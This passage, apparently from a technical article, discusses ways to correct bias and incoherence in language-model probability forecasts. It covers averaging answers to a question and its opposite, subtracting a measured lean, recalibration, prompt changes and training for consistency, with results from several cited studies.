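The log-odds average is also the price that the trader in the arbitrage measure would choose for the event. Taking logarithms of both sides of the earlier formula for that price, r, gives

ln(r/(1 − r)) = ½ [ ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln((1 − q)/q) ]

The right-hand side is the average of the log-odds of p and 1 − q. Once the trader has moved the prices there, they sum to one and nobody can make a further guaranteed profit. Paleka and colleagues show that the arbitrage-free price for any number of rewordings of one question is likewise the average of all the answers in log-odds.

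Combining the answers also comes with a guarantee about accuracy, though a limited one. Let m be the plain average and o the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

(m − o)² = ½ [ (p − o)² + (1 − q − o)² ] − E²/4

The squared error of the average is therefore lower than the mean of the two estimates' squared errors by a quarter of the squared excess, whether or not the event happens. The average can still be less accurate than the better of the two estimates. Averaging improves on the original question's Brier score only if the opposite question's score is worse by less than half the mean squared excess.

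Averaging a model's forecasts from original and reversed questions can introduce bias. Pratt and colleagues got mean forecasts from PaLM 2 of 0.2529 on the original questions and 0.3965 on the reversed ones. Their average, 0.325, is almost the same as the human traders' 0.328. But the original forecasts already matched the share of events that happened, about 0.256, so the correction would have made them 7 percentage points too high on average.

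The Brier scores were 0.1221 for the original questions and 0.1814 for the reversed ones, so the plain average scores at worst their mean, 0.152. The mean excess of −0.14 lowers this limit to 0.147. To do as well as the original questions alone, the average would need a root-mean-square excess of 0.34. The published figures don't show whether it was that large, and making PaLM 2 coherent may well have made it less accurate.

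### Asking the opposite or asking twice

Averaging any two noisy answers reduces the noise, even if both answer the same question, so a fair test of paired framing compares it with averaging two answers to one wording. Paleka and colleagues' results allow such a comparison. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, uses a model to write a related one, gets the base model's forecasts for both and returns the arbitrage-free probability. They tested it with GPT-4o mini on questions from news articles, using either the original question's opposite or a rewording as the related question.

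| Forecaster | Average V, opposites | Average V, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Combined with the opposite | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Combined with the opposite, four rounds | 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Combined with a rewording | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.176 |

Combining each question with its opposite made the model much more coherent on complement pairs, but less coherent over all ten rules of probability and less accurate. Using a rewording instead of the opposite took the same number of forecasts and improved the Brier score, so the opposite questions evidently added errors.

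Even after correction, the forecasts for a question and its opposite didn't quite sum to one. When a user asks the opposite question, ArbitrageForecaster writes the opposite of that question, which may not match the wording of the original. Feeding the corrected forecasts back into the procedure shrinks the discrepancy, but each round doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds take 16. Applying all ten checks takes 49 calls per question in a single round. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

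A stronger forecaster gives a similar picture. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the opposites. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on the opposites, and the mean squared excess was 0.0468. The formula above gives the score that plain averaging would have achieved:

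(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 = 0.152

Averaging would have left the forecasts for the original questions about as accurate as before. It would have improved the forecasts for users who asked the opposite questions, lowering the score by 14% (lower is better).

Asking the original question twice and averaging the answers would probably have improved the Brier score more. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs, the score fell to 0.1417. Averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of the error from repeat noise and averaging two removes half, so averaging two should give a score of about 0.146.

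Ten runs also cut the mean squared excess from 0.0468 to 0.0112, which implies that about 85% of the single-run excess was noise between runs. Repeats hardly helped Jev or GPT-OSS-120B because their answers barely varied. A forecaster that searches the web may find different articles each time, so it has more noise to remove.

The study doesn't report whether GPT-5.1's pairs summed to more or less than 1 on average, but one of its comparisons allows an estimate. When the researchers multiplied every forecast by the same factor, about 0.951, the mean squared excess fell to 0.0421. If the mean excess had been zero, it would have fallen only to 0.0448. The difference implies a mean excess of about +0.03, with a 95% interval of roughly +0.01 to +0.05 if the pairs are independent. GPT-5.1 therefore leaned slightly towards whatever the question asked about, but this accounts for only about 2% of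 its mean squared excess.

### Subtracting a measured lean

If the bias is constant, the tester doesn't have to ask every question twice. The tester can use a pilot set of complement pairs to measure how far the two probabilities in a pair sum above 1 on average, then subtract half of that excess from every later answer.

Subtracting a constant can reduce the mean squared excess by at most the square of the mean excess. For GPT-5.1 with search, that is the 2% reduction given above. For GPT-5.4-mini in OptimismBench, the excess averaged 13.1 points with a standard deviation of 8.8 across scenarios, so the reduction is 13.1²/(13.1² + 8.8²) = 69%. This makes GPT-5.4-mini a good candidate for the correction, unlike GPT-5.1 with search.

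A related method tries to measure the bias toward "yes" without real questions. The tester replaces the event with an empty phrase such as "N/A", records the first-token probability of "yes", and subtracts its log-odds from those of every answer. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 for the empty phrase. The correction then changes the supplier answers from 0.65 and 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.40, so the excess of their sum over 1 goes from +0.15 to −0.05.

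Bhatt and Ivanova often saw such overcorrection. A correction based on a single measurement of word preference can't account for a bias that changes with the task, or for one that doesn't depend on the word "yes", like GPT-5.6 Luna's. Complement pairs from the actual task measure the bias directly and require few extra resources.

### Recalibrating on resolved questions

Recalibration uses past outcomes to adjust future forecasts. A common version, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, α and β, to a set of resolved questions:

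log-odds of corrected forecast = α + β × log-odds of p

A positive α raises every forecast, and a β above one pushes forecasts away from 50%. Yuan and colleagues tested a version with α fixed at zero and β at √3, about 1.73, because language models often stay too close to 50%. The Brier score rose by 1.7% and the mean squared excess by 61%. This version can't correct an overall bias toward yes or no, because α is zero. Stretching the log-odds also widens the gap between the two estimates in a pair. For example, 0.62 and 0.48 become 0.70 and 0.47, which raises the excess from 0.10 to 0.17. Fitting α and β to the model's record might have worked better.

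Fitting a correction on only one wording of each question can make the answers to the opposite wording worse. Suppose a model has an affirmation bias of 4 points and also overrates the events on a particular platform by 8 points, perhaps because most of the platform's questions resolve no. Its answers to the original questions are then 12 points too high, and its answers to the opposite questions are 4 points too low. A correction fitted to the original questions subtracts about 12 points, which would leave the answers to the opposite questions about 16 points too low.

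Reversing a random half of the questions before fitting separates the affirmation bias from the model's misjudgment of the events. The average error over the mixed set is 4 points, which is the affirmation bias alone. After the correction, the originals are 8 points too high and the opposites 8 points too low, so each pair sums to one and only the misjudgment remains. The tester can correct that too by fitting a third number, which is added for originals and subtracted for opposites. This number depends on the source of the questions as much as on the model, so a value fitted to questions from a forecasting platform shouldn't be used for questions written from news reports. Combining paired answers can't remove a valence tilt, but a similar term for good and bad outcomes can correct it.

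Measuring affirmation bias from outcomes takes many resolved questions, because each outcome is 1 or 0 and individual errors are large. If the Brier score is 0.17, the tester needs about 830 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 4 points. With the same bias, the two probabilities in a complement pair would sum to an average of 8 points over 100%. If those sums have a standard deviation of 17 points, about 35 pairs would be enough. It therefore makes sense to estimate affirmation bias from pairs and save the resolved questions for errors that pairs can't reveal.

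### Warnings and better prompts

Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often show an optimism bias and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They compared this fall with the model's score of +10.0 and concluded that the warning removed about a third of the bias.

The comparison mixes two quantities. GPT-5.4's answers averaged about 55 over the two wordings, so 49.5 is probably the average of P(success) and 100 − P(failure), which was about 49 in the pilot. The excess cancels out of that average. If this reading is right, the warning made the model more pessimistic, as it was written to do, but the result doesn't show how the excess changed. If 49.5 were instead the average of all the answers, a fall of 3.5 points would have reduced the excess by 7 points, not by a third. Cho and Koshiyama report that the score stayed positive, but measuring the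 change in the excess requires the paired answers with and without the warning.

General advice on forecasting doesn't help much. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones et al., 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. No prompt improved the Brier score significantly after a correction for the number of tests. Warnings about overconfidence and anchoring changed it by 0.001 or less. Prompts about past frequencies did best, improving it by 0.011 to 0.014, which could be chance. Two elaborate prompts made it clearly worse. One asked for Bayesian reasoning (0.030 worse), and the other had the model propose several forecasts and choose among them (0.033 worse).

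The prompts also barely changed the average forecast, which was 45.3% with the plain request and between 42.7% and 47.9% with the others. Since the models received each question in only one direction, these shifts can't show whether a prompt reduced affirmation bias.

Giving a model facts can work better than giving it a method. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had been in each range. Telling the model to count the returns itself and then apply its judgment made it much less coherent.

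### Several estimates in one reply

Another idea is to ask for several estimates and average them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates with weights. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% when asked for a single probability and values from 0.5% to 5% when asked for five, with a weighted average of 1.925%. Estimates written in one reply depend on one another, so they aren't equivalent to answers from five separate requests. If every estimate has the same bias, the average will have it too.

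Jhang planned 45 tests on current models in advance, covering several known biases in judgment. Eleven showed an effect in a consistent direction, but only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and in that case the five-estimate format increased GPT-OSS-120B's error. A later experiment tested the effects of asking for weights and using them separately. Asking for weights raised the error on probability problems with known answers by 2.75 percentage points and widened the gap between answers to differently framed versions of a problem by 3.88 points. Using the weights instead of a simple average changed these figures by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from asking for them.

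### Two outcomes in one question

A two-option question names both outcomes in one prompt, for example "How likely is it that the rate will be below 4.00%, and how likely is it that it will be 4.00% or higher?" With both outcomes in the prompt, the model can make its answers sum to one, and the tester can rescale them if they don't. This takes only one call. Andrews and Sarkar found that this format made answers more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when they paired events that weren't complements, so the gain came from including the opposite outcome and not simply from asking two questions at once.

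Making probabilities more coherent may not make them more accurate. Jhang asked for the probabilities of three exhaustive options together and rescaled them, which gave a limited improvement on one error measure but no confirmed gain in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 its own forecasts for a group of related questions and told it to make them consistent. The revised forecasts were perfectly consistent, but the Brier score worsened by 4.0%.

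A two-option question can also hide a bias instead of removing it. The model may favour the option listed first, as most of the models Braun tested did when choosing between two named answers on legal texts. The two probabilities would still sum to one, so their sum would not reveal this bias. To detect it, testers should present the options in both orders on a sample of questions and compare the answers.

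### Training a model to be consistent

Training a model to forecast doesn't automatically make it coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on forecasting questions lowered Qwen3-8B's average V by 15% over all of Paleka and colleagues' checks, but raised it from 0.043 to 0.063 on complement pairs. If training rewards accuracy on only one wording, it doesn't directly reward answering the opposite question consistently.

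Yuan and colleagues explicitly trained a model for consistency. For each question, they generated an opposite, a series of narrower or broader events and, where possible, a full set of rival outcomes, for about seven questions in all. GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then took all the forecasts and GPT-5.1's reasons as input and produced new forecasts. Its training gave roughly equal weight to the Brier score, coherence and staying close to the original forecasts.

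| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in mean squared excess |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −89% |
| Trained without the coherence penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −85% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −76% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |

The "nearest coherent forecasts" change the numbers as little as possible while satisfying every rule. For a single complement pair, this gives the plain average.

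When trained without the coherence penalty, the model was just as accurate but less coherent. Without the reasons, it was almost as coherent but lost most of its gain in accuracy. The reasons let it judge which of two conflicting forecasts had the better evidence, while a formula has to treat them alike. The Brier score improved by 20% on the opposite questions, whose outcomes were not used in training.

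The ten-run average is much simpler than the trained model and needs no training. Their Brier scores were not significantly different, but the average left more than twice as much squared excess.

### Choosing a correction

If a correction forces the two answers in a pair to sum to one, a zero excess can't show that it worked. Answering 50% to every question would also give a zero excess. The correction has to be tested on something it didn't fix in advance, such as new pairs, a different wording or actual outcomes. The benchmark for paired framing is using the same number of model calls on the original question.

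| Error pattern | Correction | Calls per forecast | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess about equal for likely and unlikely events | Subtract half the mean excess | 1, after a pilot of about 90 pairs | Mean excess near zero on new pairs, with no worse a Brier score |
| Excess largest near even odds and small near 0 and 1 | Log-odds average of p and 1 − q | 2 | Better Brier score than two runs of the original question |
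| Excess rises with likelihood, but only in the version with "not" | Word the opposite without "not", or use the original question alone | 2 or 1 | Excess no longer rises with likelihood |
| Excess varies widely between runs of the same pair | Average repeated answers | 5 to 10 | Mean squared excess and Brier score both fall as runs are added |
| One wording much more accurate than the other | Use the better wording alone | 1 | Lower Brier score than the paired average on later questions |
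| Pairs sum to one, but good outcomes come out too high | Recalibrate with a term for valence | 1, plus resolved questions | Average error near zero for good and bad outcomes separately |
| Events from one source overrated in both wordings | Recalibrate with a term for original or opposite | 1, plus resolved questions | Average error near zero on later questions from that source |
| Users who ask opposite questions need matching answers cheaply | Two-option question | 1 | Same answers when the options change places |
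| Many related forecasts conflict | Train a model to reconcile them | About 7 forecasts, plus the reconciling model | Better coherence and Brier score on later questions than ten runs give |
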